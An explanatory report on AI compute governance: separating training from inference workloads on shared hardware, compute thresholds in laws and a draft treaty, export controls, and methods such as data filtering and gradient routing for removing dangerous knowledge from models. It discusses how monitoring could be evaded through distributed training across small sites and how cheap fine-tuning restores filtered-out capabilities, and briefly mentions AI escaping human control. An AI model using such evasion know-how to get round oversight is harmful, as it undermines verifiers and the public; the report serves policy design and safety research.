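# Restricting which AI workloads may share hardware or operators

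## What AI workloads share, and why anyone would separate them

A separation rule forbids certain AI computing jobs, or workloads, from sharing chips, buildings or operating companies with other AI workloads. Such a rule might keep the training of new models off the machines that serve existing models to the public, or keep military work out of a commercial data centre. The idea appears in drafts of international agreements, in export control and in military computing. Workloads ordinarily share these resources because sharing saves money.

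In a hypothetical example, an operator has a cluster of 2,000 AI chips and two customers. By day, the first customer's chatbot uses every chip. At night, when most of its users are asleep, the chatbot needs only 500, so the operator rents the other 1,500 to the second customer, who trains a new model on them until morning. The Chinese company DeepSeek does much the same with its own workloads. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, a repost of DeepSeek's account of its service, describes running the chatbot on all machines during the daytime peak and moving some of them to research and training at night.

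### The levels of sharing

"The same hardware" can mean several things, and what two workloads have in common depends on the level at which they meet.

| Level | What it is | What two workloads share there |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | A processor for AI arithmetic with its own fast memory | Memory, arithmetic units, the chip's power budget |
| Server | A machine with several chips, often eight, plus ordinary processors | Operating system, network cards, power supply, administrator rights on the machine |
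| Pod | A small group of chips with very fast links between them | The fast links and their switches |
| Cluster | Many chips or pods on one network, able to work on one job | The wider network, storage, the software that assigns jobs to chips |
| Site | A building or campus | Grid connection, cooling, guards, technicians, outside data lines |
| Operator | The organisation that runs the hardware | Staff, administrator accounts, records, management |

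A tenant is a customer or team that runs workloads on an operator's hardware. The tenant and operator can belong to the same company, as at DeepSeek. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) classifies a firm as a compute provider even if it mainly supplies its own teams, so that an AI company cannot avoid a rule by calling its use internal.

Workloads separated only at a low level still share everything above it. If the operator moves the second customer to different chips in the same servers, the two workloads no longer share chip memory, but the same administrators can still reach both. Workloads on different servers in the same cluster still share a network. Sites and operators fit this order less neatly, since two operators can rent halls in one building and one operator can run many sites.

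Workloads can take turns on a chip, as in the day-and-night example, or run on it together. *DeltaServe* (2026) describes a system in which one chip answers users while also fine-tuning, or further training, an existing model. The purpose is to use idle capacity. Operators buy enough chips for the busiest moments, but in the six months of records behind *DeltaServe*, the average load was roughly 60% of that capacity. A rule that bars other work from the remaining 40% makes the operator pay for unused capacity every day, whether or not anyone meant to misuse the chips.

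### Training, inference and the counting of operations

An AI model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to calculate an output from an input. Training changes the weights, while inference uses them without changing them to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's replies.

In a training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model (the forward pass), measure how far off its predictions were, trace the error back to the individual weights (the backward pass) and adjust them. Pre-training starts with an untrained model and repeats this step over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the process on a trained model with a smaller set of examples. *DeltaServe* uses a variant of fine-tuning called LoRA, which needs fewer resources because it trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

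People measure the amount of computing in FLOP, floating-point operations, each of them roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP is a total, while FLOP per second is a speed:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × share of the peak in real use × seconds

According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, calculating with 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. If the 1,500 chips in the example above are H100s and work at the same speed per chip for eight hours a night, they do about 4 × 10²² FLOP on the first night and pass 10²⁴ on the 24th.

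As a rule of thumb, generating one token (a word or part of a word) takes about two operations per weight, and training on one token takes about six, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Training a model of 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or one and a half nights of the second customer's time.

Reinforcement learning makes the line between training and inference harder to draw. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe it as a loop of generating, evaluating and updating. The system takes a batch of tasks, say mathematics problems, and has the current model produce several attempts at each. This stage, the rollout, is inference. A checking program or another model then scores the attempts. An update shifts the weights towards the attempts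 that scored well, the new weights go back to the chips that generate, and the loop starts again. In the simplest arrangement each stage waits for the one before:

time per step = rollout + scoring + update + copying of the new weights

Rollout takes the largest part of the time per step. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and, for workloads with long outputs, over 90%. In their own smaller tests, it took 49%, rising to 58% when the model reasoned at greater length. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that rollout takes 70% of computational resources when outputs may run to 16,000 tokens. Scoring often adds more inference because a second model does the grading.

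These are mostly shares of time, and generation's share of FLOP can be much lower. By the rule of thumb above, a system that generates each token once and learns from it once spends two operations per weight on generation and six on learning, so generation accounts for a quarter of the total. Generation takes so long because the chips must keep reloading the weights from memory, and *SortedRL* explains that the speed of the memory limits how fast they can work. Generation's share of FLOP rises when some attempts contribute nothing to learning. In one common method, the update compares each attempt's score with the average of its group, so a group in which every attempt earns the same score adds nothing to the update.

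Rollout also runs on the same inference software that companies use to serve the public. Unlike in ordinary serving, the outputs become training data, the slowest attempt holds up the whole step, and fresh weights keep arriving. But anyone who writes a rule that permits inference and forbids training has to account for a form of training in which most of the chips may spend most of their time on inference. Public serving and training can even share a chip. *ROSE* (2026) describes a system that keeps both a public-facing model and a model in training in each chip's memory and fits rollouts into the gaps between users' requests. Those gaps are wide, since the arithmetic units on its serving chips were busy only 18.9% of the time on average.

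### Reasons for keeping workloads apart

The most ambitious reason for separating workloads is to let people keep using today's AI models while preventing anyone from training stronger ones. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, build their draft treaty around this aim. The treaty would allow existing services to keep running but ban large training runs, and inspectors would monitor chips to tell the two apart. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) starts from the same distinction between inference on existing models and large-scale training.

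The argument depends on inference being fairly harmless. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much, and they expected monitoring to become harder as models improved. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, from June 2026, no longer exempts inference and considers automatic filters on all prompts and outputs to catch forbidden research. It acknowledges that the filters would give high confidence only if they covered virtually all the relevant clusters, because inference needs relatively few chips. If that is right, separating training from inference would not be enough on its own to prevent forbidden research.

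Others worry about particular capabilities. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that advanced systems could lower barriers to weapons of mass destruction and escape human control. They give the example of a rule requiring developers to test how far a new model helps people obtain such weapons, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing it widely. A separation rule would fit naturally with this one, since it could keep a model that fails the tests on machines with no public users, but the paper does not propose separate hardware.

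Governments already separate military from civilian computing, for two purposes. One is to keep computing power away from a rival's forces. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an export rule, justifies its limits by saying that rented computing power can train and run models for weapons development, espionage and cyberattacks. The other purpose is to protect a government's own secrets. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Pentagon classified AI push expected to drive demand for rugged embedded computing* reports that the US Defense Department has signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others to deploy advanced AI inside classified networks. Suppliers with large civilian businesses therefore also work inside the military's closed networks.

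Finally, separation can make inspection easier. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues asks states to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computer hardware, so that inspectors encounter fewer machines with an innocent explanation. They borrow the idea from START I, the 1991 US-Soviet nuclear arms treaty, which barred intercontinental missiles from space-launch sites for the same reason. Data centres commonly mix the two kinds of hardware, though, and Scher and colleagues do not press the point hard because they accept that rearranging them could cause more trouble than it saves.

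### Preventing, detecting and punishing

Suppose a rule forbids the second customer from training on chips that also serve the chatbot. The operator could make the forbidden run impossible, an inspector could detect it, or a court could penalise it afterwards. A workable rule probably needs all three, but the three require different equipment and fail in different ways.

Prevention acts before or during the run. The operator can refuse the job, or the hardware can be unable to perform it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that would be useful only for inference, but doubts that most of today's inference chips qualify, since their owners could likely adapt them for training without much effort. The draft treaty takes the blunter approach of requiring owners to switch off any set of chips if inspectors cannot establish what it is doing.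 Prevention also burdens honest users, who lose flexibility and have machines sitting idle.

Detection does not restrict how hardware is used and relies on evidence instead. Baker and colleagues divide the task into checking that an operator's declared workloads are what the operator claims and checking that there are no undeclared ones. An inspector could confirm every entry in the night log and still not know about a job that was never logged. Detection can also come too late. The second customer could finish the run of 6 × 10²² FLOP on the second night, well before a monthly audit. Detecting the run after that can support a penalty but cannot undo the training, and a finished model is easy to copy.

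Punishment works only on someone within reach who has something to lose. It does not require proof of the forbidden run, because a rule can treat refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a violation in itself, as Baker and colleagues point out. Heim and colleagues would have cloud companies keep records, verify what customers do and cut off those who break the rules. Combining detection and enforcement in one device is risky, however, because a monitor that can shut down a rival's data centre could be used as a weapon. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any such action.

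### The law at the end of 2026

Most AI rules regulate developers, the models they release or the export of chips. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, governments in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States were working on reporting duties for AI firms and compute providers, and had begun to regulate models with potentially harmful capabilities. These rules do not determine which workloads may share hardware or operators.

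The closest US law comes to a separation rule is a Bureau of Industry and Security export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, exporters of advanced AI chips need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Linked data centres count together towards this limit. The rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a listed group of countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a total of about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s, the figure that The Vanguard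 USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also gives.

If the cluster in the example is in Finland and the second customer has a Chinese parent company, the arrangement needs a licence, because the cluster's 1,500 H100s are about twice the limit. With 700 chips it would not need one, at least under this provision. A data centre that later takes on such a customer must also apply, so the duty can arise without any chip moving. It applies whether the customer trains a model or only runs one, and regardless of the chatbot running alongside. What the customer runs matters only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) describes a narrow exclusion for these systems, provided that they are not generative.

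US defence rules come closer to physical separation, but they sort workloads by how secret the data is. Salesforce's *What is IL5* describes the military's "impact levels" for cloud services. Software barriers between tenants are enough for public and less sensitive information, and physical separation starts at level 5, which covers highly sensitive but unclassified material. An earlier revision of the defence department's cloud security guide had already made higher authorisation possible for providers that offered physical separation, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. Congress has also separated by staff, through a section of the annual defence act that bars citizens of "foreign countries of concern" from the department's cloud resources, according to GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*.

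None of these federal rules forbids two workloads from sharing a machine on the basis of what a model can do. Finding out whether the same is true of the AI laws of the European Union, China and the US states would require a separate reading of each. The American position may also change. The export rule is interim and open for comment until 19 January 2027, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report a push in Congress for stricter chip controls in the year-end defence bill.

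## Choosing what to separate and at which level

The drafter of a separation rule has to specify which workloads must stay apart and how far apart. The workloads can be defined by activity, training run size, named model, capability, end use or developer. The required separation can range from different chips to different companies. These choices largely determine what a verifier (the regulator, auditor or foreign state that checks compliance) has to observe, and some are much harder to observe than others.

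### Describing the workload

The simplest rule separates workloads by activity and bans training where inference takes place. A verifier would then have to establish whether a model's weights are changing. They clearly are when the customer who rents 1,500 chips at night trains a new model, but reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it includes long stretches of inference. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues counts any process that optimises a model's parameters as training, and lists reinforcement learning by name. It does not specify how to treat a case where one cluster generates the model's attempts and a distant one updates the weights. A drafter could extend the definition to everything that feeds the update, but the verifier would then have to find out where a cluster's outputs go.

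The distinction between training models and running them may also become less clear. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, points to models that do more of their computing while answering and models that produce training data for other models. A rule based on activity also has no minimum size, so it would forbid a student from adjusting a tiny model on a machine that serves the public.

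Adding a minimum size solves the student's problem. The verifier can estimate a run's size from the hardware and its running time, or from the number of weights in the model and the amount of training text. Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both estimates, because a large gap between them suggests an error or a false report. A cloud company can supply much of the hardware estimate without seeing the model.

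The border cases for a size limit concern which computation to add up. The night customer stops every morning, after about 4 × 10²² FLOP. The run would always be legal under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per session, but would become illegal on the 24th night under a cumulative limit of the same size. The EU AI Act uses a cumulative total, and one of its recitals includes in that total activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment. Erben and colleagues suggest counting all computation that contributes directly to the deployed model's weights, then listing exceptions. The number format matters too, since an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Scher and colleagues count the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

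A rule can also name a model, for instance one that has failed a safety test. The verifier then needs a way to recognise the model's weights and to decide whether a modified copy still counts as the same model. European Commission guidelines address the similar question of when a company that modifies a model takes on its provider's duties. As Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains, the Commission presumes that a change is significant if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. A customer who uses 6 × 10²² FLOP to modify a model without systemic risk, and cannot estimate its original training compute, would therefore exceed the limit of about 3.3 × 10²².

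The one-third formula would be a poor guide for a separation rule. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission expects few current modifications to reach its threshold. But Erben and colleagues report that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can substantially improve particular skills with comparatively little computation, so a dangerous model could become more dangerous and still count as the same model under the formula. A rule that recognises only exact copies errs the other way, because a harmless change to a few weights is enough to evade it. A rule that names a model should probably cover everything derived from it, and let the owner of a derivative argue for an exemption.

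Separating workloads by capability would come closest to targeting what people fear. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the resulting system can do, but they limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Erben and colleagues add that computation predicts average performance over many tasks better than performance on any single task. A verifier would need test results, and the rule would need to specify which test to use, how hard testers must try and who decides borderline results. This approach would work only if developers can keep capabilities apart within a model.

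Separating workloads by end use requires the verifier to learn what a customer wants the computation for, and it can learn little about that from the chips. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledges that it is difficult to tell benign AI activity from dangerous activity. The draft agreement avoids part of the problem by presuming that unauthorised development beyond its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says. Its technical body may also grant exemptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but a company that trains one model for both drug discovery and general conversation would still need a ruling.

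The developer's identity is usually the easiest thing to check, because the evidence consists of company registers, contracts and payments. Subsidiaries, resellers and joint projects can be borderline cases. Freshfields reports that when a consortium builds a model, the EU guidelines usually treat the coordinator as the provider, but sometimes the consortium itself. Identity is also a crude guide to what a workload does. A rule based on the customer's country would cover a customer from a listed country that only translates manuals, but miss a domestic customer training something dangerous.

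Size and identity are thus the most practical criteria, although neither is the danger itself. A drafter can use one of them to select workloads and then test only those for activity or capability, so that fewer workloads need the more demanding test.

### Compute thresholds in three texts

Governments and researchers have mostly chosen to distinguish workloads by size. Each of the three texts below shows how to tie a legal duty to an amount of computation, though none simply orders training and inference onto different machines.

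| Text | Threshold for a run | Threshold for hardware | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ if mainly on biological sequence data | 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre, with links above 100 Gbit/s | Reports to the government |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None in this provision | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, with duties to notify, test and secure the model |
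| Draft agreement of Scher and colleagues | Monitoring above 10²² FLOP; ban above 10²⁴, or above 10²³ for further training of older models | More than 16 H100-equivalents, by speed or memory | Only in declared, monitored sites |

The executive order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the security of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. Owners of clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second had to report their location and capacity. A cluster of that size needs about 100,000 H100s running at their full 16-bit speed, and at half that speed it would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 23 days. The two thresholds therefore covered roughly the same companies.

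The order also combined size with other criteria. It set a lower threshold for models trained primarily on biological data, using the training material as a proxy for a dangerous capability. The word "primarily" left it unclear whether that threshold covered a model trained half on gene sequences and half on ordinary text. Another provision combined size with identity by requiring the Commerce Department to propose rules under which US cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models with possible uses in cyberattacks. Foreign resellers would have had to pass on the same information. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records the revocation of the whole order on 20 January 2025.

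Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and the authorities can also classify a model below that threshold as a systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met the threshold or will meet it. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, because 10²⁵ would capture too many models of earlier generations. They think the threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer study. They also suggest tying it to progress, for instance by setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

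Scher and colleagues' threshold, by contrast, has to fall over time, because they want to stop anyone from reaching a given level of capability, and improved methods can reach it with less computation. They set the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, below the 3 × 10²⁴ that DeepSeek used for its V3 model, partly to leave room for such improvements. A drafter who copies a number from one text into the other will have the wrong rule within a few years, even if the number suited both at signing.

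Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would remain legal under the agreement, but only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer would have to show them the training code and data beforehand and use only methods on an approved list. Further training of models that predate the agreement would be capped at 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models already trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, many of them free to download. They saw no way to stop people from running these models, but thought large modifications could be prevented.

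### The draft agreement's line between sites

Of the three texts, the agreement comes closest to a separation rule, in its hardware provision. Every "covered chip cluster" must be in a declared site that is open to inspection. Owners may keep smaller groups of chips elsewhere if they do not combine them, rotate them among sites to evade monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. Countries would have 120 days to move covered clusters into declared sites.

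The agreement covers a group of chips if it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents and the chips are in the same place, the links between their servers total more than 25 Gbit/s, or the chips work together over a network. The executive order required all three of a single data centre, fast links and high capacity. A company with two connected data centres, each just under the order's capacity limit, would have avoided the order's cluster test but not the agreement's. The agreement's wording also has odd results. Three servers with eight H100s each, in one building, count as a covered cluster. If two unrelated firms in an office block own 12 H100s each, their 24 chips appear to count as one too, although neither firm could have known.

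Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 chips as a compromise. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own a set. A lower threshold would be safer, and they mention 8 as a possible revision, but inspectors would struggle to find groups that small. Scher and colleagues expect little trouble locating sites with 100,000 chips, but *Is a pause enforceable* says that nobody can be certain there are no hidden facilities even of that size.

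The first version of the definition measured only computing speed, so someone could have spread a forbidden run over many sites, each too small to meet the definition. The agreement already forbade this, but a ban is of limited use if no single site looks suspicious. In April 2026, *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, announced an added limit on memory. A group of chips is now also covered if its fast memory exceeds 1,280 gigabytes, the amount on 16 H100s.

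MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of such a scheme and makes it use five times as many sites. These figures are rough because they come from a simulator that extends published experiments to scales nobody has tried. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists memory limits alongside whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting, which suggests he does not expect the definition to be enough on its own. The revision also makes the rule stricter for some honest owners, because chips with twice an H100's memory for the same speed reach the limit at 8 H100-equivalents.

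### What sixteen chips can do

Suppose that someone tries to carry out a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the executive order's threshold, on 16 unmonitored chips. Each performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the 16-bit speed of an H100, and spends half its capacity on useful work:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) = 6.25 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 1,980 years

With 8-bit numbers, the run would take roughly 990 years, so a single site below the limit cannot repeat a run of this size. Buying newer chips does not help, because the limit is set in H100-equivalents rather than in number of chips.

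Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, 16 chips would need about 24 years to train an equally capable model after four years of progress, and 11 months after seven. To keep the original margin, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about 5 after one year and to less than one after three. Progress is also uneven. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

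This is why the agreement restricts research as well as hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* argues generally that AI progress depends on computation, algorithms and data, so gains in one can cancel limits on another. A separation rule based on size has the same weakness, and without control over research it needs a threshold that can be lowered quickly.

The calculation also assumes that the user trains a model from scratch. The agreement caps further training of an older model at 10²³ operations. At the 8-bit speed that Scher and colleagues use, an unmonitored site with 16 H100s could reach that cap in about 73 days and then exceed it. The 16-chip limit is a strong barrier to building a large model from scratch, but it does little to prevent someone from modifying an existing one.

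### Choosing the level

After describing the workloads, the drafter must specify in the rule what they may still share. The table compares five levels of separation by how strong the barrier is, how much it costs and how easy it is to check.

| Level | Strength | Cost | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Weak: the workloads still share networks and administrators | Low if chips can change jobs freely | Hard: software can reassign a chip in moments |
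| Pod | Strong against large training runs if links between pods are slow | Moderate: pods remain useful for smaller jobs | Fairly easy if inspectors can examine the cables |
| Cluster | Strong against accidental mixing, since network and storage are separate | Spare chips for each cluster | Fairly easy, but someone can add a cable later |
| Site | Stronger, since guards and technicians can differ too | High: a second building, power supply and staff | Easy to count chips, harder to exclude remote links |
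| Operator | Strong against insiders, weak against companies that cooperate | High: separate management, contracts and systems | Easy on paper, but says little about the chips |

The best level of separation depends on the reason for the rule. If the aim is to prevent large training runs, two workloads can safely share a building as long as their chips cannot work on one job. Using a second building would add cost but little safety. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of 128 chips with fast internal links and very slow external ones. Such a group could still exchange text with users but could not efficiently join a larger training run.

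If the aim is to protect secrets, workloads need separate operators, or at least separate staff. Slow links between them matter less, because an administrator with access to both sides can copy data from either. If the aim is to make inspection easier, it makes sense to separate workloads by site, where inspectors can count machines and watch doors. But separate sites protect against forbidden training less than the distance between them suggests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends focusing on chips and their supply chain instead of data centres, because advances in distributed training will let many centres act as one.

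Levels can also work against one another. Under the draft agreement, the owner of a small but covered cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely. This helps inspectors but puts more unrelated tenants in one building. A country that wanted both monitoring and separation would need a further barrier inside the site. Military and intelligence clusters pose a similar difficulty. Scher and colleagues would allow less physical access for foreign inspectors and more automated checks at the most sensitive sites, but they concede that other members may find this unfair.

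A rule can let chips switch between kinds of workload every night, as in the example, or assign them permanently to one. Nightly switching saves money, but the verifier has to track every change. The draft agreement requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips to another place, and a separation rule could require the same notice before chips switch workloads. The operator could then adapt to slow changes in demand, but not to the difference between day and night.

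### The cost of splitting a pool

This example illustrates how much sharing hardware can save. Two workloads each need 100 chips on average, with a standard deviation of 20 (the usual measure of how much demand varies around its average). The operator keeps two standard deviations of extra chips in reserve.

Apart: 2 × (100 + 2 × 20) = 280 chips

Pooled: 200 + 2 × √(20² + 20²) ≈ 257 chips

Separating the workloads takes 280 chips, 23 (about 9%) more than a shared pool. The pool needs fewer because the workloads are independent, so demand for one is often low when demand for the other peaks. If both always peaked together, the pool would also need 280 chips.

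The number of extra chips that separation requires depends more on the number of compartments than on the number of workloads. Ten such workloads need about 1,126 chips in a single pool, about 1,179 in two pools of five workloads each (less than 5% more), and 1,400 in ten separate pools (24% more). A rule that creates two large classes of work therefore requires far fewer extra chips than one that gives every tenant its own hardware.

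Separating workloads takes more extra hardware when they complement each other. In the day-and-night example, the chatbot needs all 2,000 chips at its peak, so it must keep them all. The training customer uses 1,500 chips for eight hours a day, and 500 chips running around the clock could do the same work. Separating the two therefore raises the total from 2,000 chips to 2,500, an increase of 25%. If each training run must start in the evening and finish by morning, the customer needs 1,500 chips of its own and the increase is 75%. In both cases, 1,500 of the chatbot's chips stand idle at night.

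These figures leave out the second network, the duplicate storage and the extra staff, and they are based on invented demand. The load records behind *DeltaServe* show that operators have idle capacity to share, but not how much of it a given barrier would waste. Scher and colleagues give no figure for the cost of moving AI chips away from other hardware. A regulator should ask operators for their hourly demand by class of workload and repeat the calculation before choosing the level of separation.

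### A model clause

The following clause combines activity with size and separates at the level of the cluster. The numbers are illustrative.

> An operator may not run covered training in a cluster that serves a model to outside users. Covered training means all computing that changes a model's weights, or that generates or scores outputs for such a change, if the total of this computing for the model will foreseeably exceed 10²³ FLOP. A cluster means any set of chips that work on one job, or whose servers exchange data at more than 25 Gbit/s in total. A chip may move between a training cluster and a serving cluster only after the operator gives the verifier 14 days' notice. If the verifier cannot establish which of the two a workload belongs in, the operator must suspend the workload.

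The night customer's run would foreseeably pass 10²³ FLOP on the third night, so the clause forbids it from the first night. The operator could comply by dividing the hall into two clusters with a slow connection between them. Both clusters could share the same building and administrators, so the clause does nothing to protect secrets.

The clause leaves several cases undecided. Read literally, it covers an hour of fine-tuning if the original model took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, because the cumulative total is already over the limit. The drafter could count only new computation, as the draft agreement does for older models, but this would permit modifications that change a model substantially with little computation. The words "outputs for such a change" are also unclear. Another company might later train on the chatbot's replies without the operator's knowledge, and the clause does not specify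 whether that matters. The clause also does not cover a developer that runs a powerful model only for its own staff, since such a model has no outside users.

Someone also needs the power to change the clause's numbers. At the historical rate of progress, in three years 10²³ FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, which is close to the compute used for all of DeepSeek-V3's training. Erben and colleagues suggest a review twice a year. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their proposed technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

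## Testing whether a capability can be kept apart

A rule can keep a dangerous capability on its own machines only if developers can remove that capability from the models that run everywhere else. This is easy with software services but usually hard with AI models, although researchers have found several ways to make some kinds of knowledge removable.

### Services and capabilities

Suppose the operator of the 2,000-chip cluster also runs a translation service. The service has its own program files, process and permissions, such as the right to read a particular database. To move it, the operator copies the files to another server, deletes them from the first and cancels the permissions there. The first server can no longer translate, and an inspector can confirm this by listing its files and processes.

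A chatbot translates using the same billions of weights that handle grammar, arithmetic and chemistry, so there is no separate translation file for the operator to move. Copying the weights to a second cluster gives that cluster all of the chatbot's abilities and leaves them on the first. Deleting the weights from the first cluster removes the whole chatbot from it. The operator can tell the chatbot to refuse translations, but anyone who gets around that instruction can still obtain them.

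In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) tested this kind of model by removing the most heavily weighted experts in one layer at a time and measuring the rise in loss, which is the error in the model's predictions of the next token. In the early and middle layers, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083, which the model could tolerate. In a late layer, removing two raised it by 0.155. Most of these experts can evidently stand in for one another, so deleting one does not remove the model's knowledge of a subject such as chemistry or law.

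A developer who wants a capability to be separable therefore has to plan for it. They can withhold the relevant training data, confine what the model learns from it to removable weights, train parts of the model separately, or try to erase the knowledge afterwards.

### Leaving the knowledge out

The best-known test of data filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without texts related to biological weapons. They listed suspicious terms from 24,453 relevant documents and sent any training text with at least two of those terms to a small classifier model, which decided whether to remove it. Over 90% of the texts had too few of the terms to need the classifier, so filtering added less than 1% to the computation.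 A stricter version removed every text the list caught, about 8% of the main training text.

The test questions came from WMDP, a public question set that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge without containing it. When the filtered models rated each possible answer separately, they did about as well as random guessing, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no decline in unrelated subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected after training.

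The fine-tuning still took very little compute. At six operations per weight per token, it used about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/800 of the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring would start under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) interpret the same experiment less favourably in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They take it to show that this much fine-tuning restores the lost performance, and estimate that one such run costs about $50 if the data is already available. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the real obstacle. The WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material may be harder to put together.

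In other fields, most of the data is public. Maiwald and colleagues studied models that learn from protein sequences, training models of 8 million to 3 billion weights, some of them without viral proteins. As the models grew, the unfiltered ones became much better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. The filtered ones improved only 36% as much on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the withheld sequences then reversed the effect of filtering, using at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about $80 of H100 time. Larger models took more compute to restore, so the compute needed might become a serious obstacle at much greater sizes, but the researchers trained each model only once and used a single model design.

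Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using knowledge supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the abstract before answering. A public chatbot with web search could therefore look up much of what its developer had filtered out, although the researchers point out that a person with the same search tool could too.

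### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filters miss some unwanted material, because a history of medicine may contain a page of virology. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed letting the model learn the unwanted material in reserved weights, which the developer deletes after training. The method blocks some of the gradients, the corrections to the weights computed in the backward pass, depending on the text, so that a virology paper changes only the weights reserved for virology.

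In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a refined version on a model of 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of every layer for biology: one of 32 attention heads, which relate tokens to one another, and 64 of 4,096 units in the part that processes each token. Articles labelled as biology could change only these weights. For some of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off, which trained the rest of the model to work without them. They trained the model normally on the remaining text, which was most of the total.

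The reserved weights absorbed biology knowledge even from unlabelled text. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, but after they deleted the reserved weights, the model's Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of that amount. Restoring the Wikipedia model's biology knowledge took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as after strict filtering. The method made training about 5% less efficient on general knowledge.

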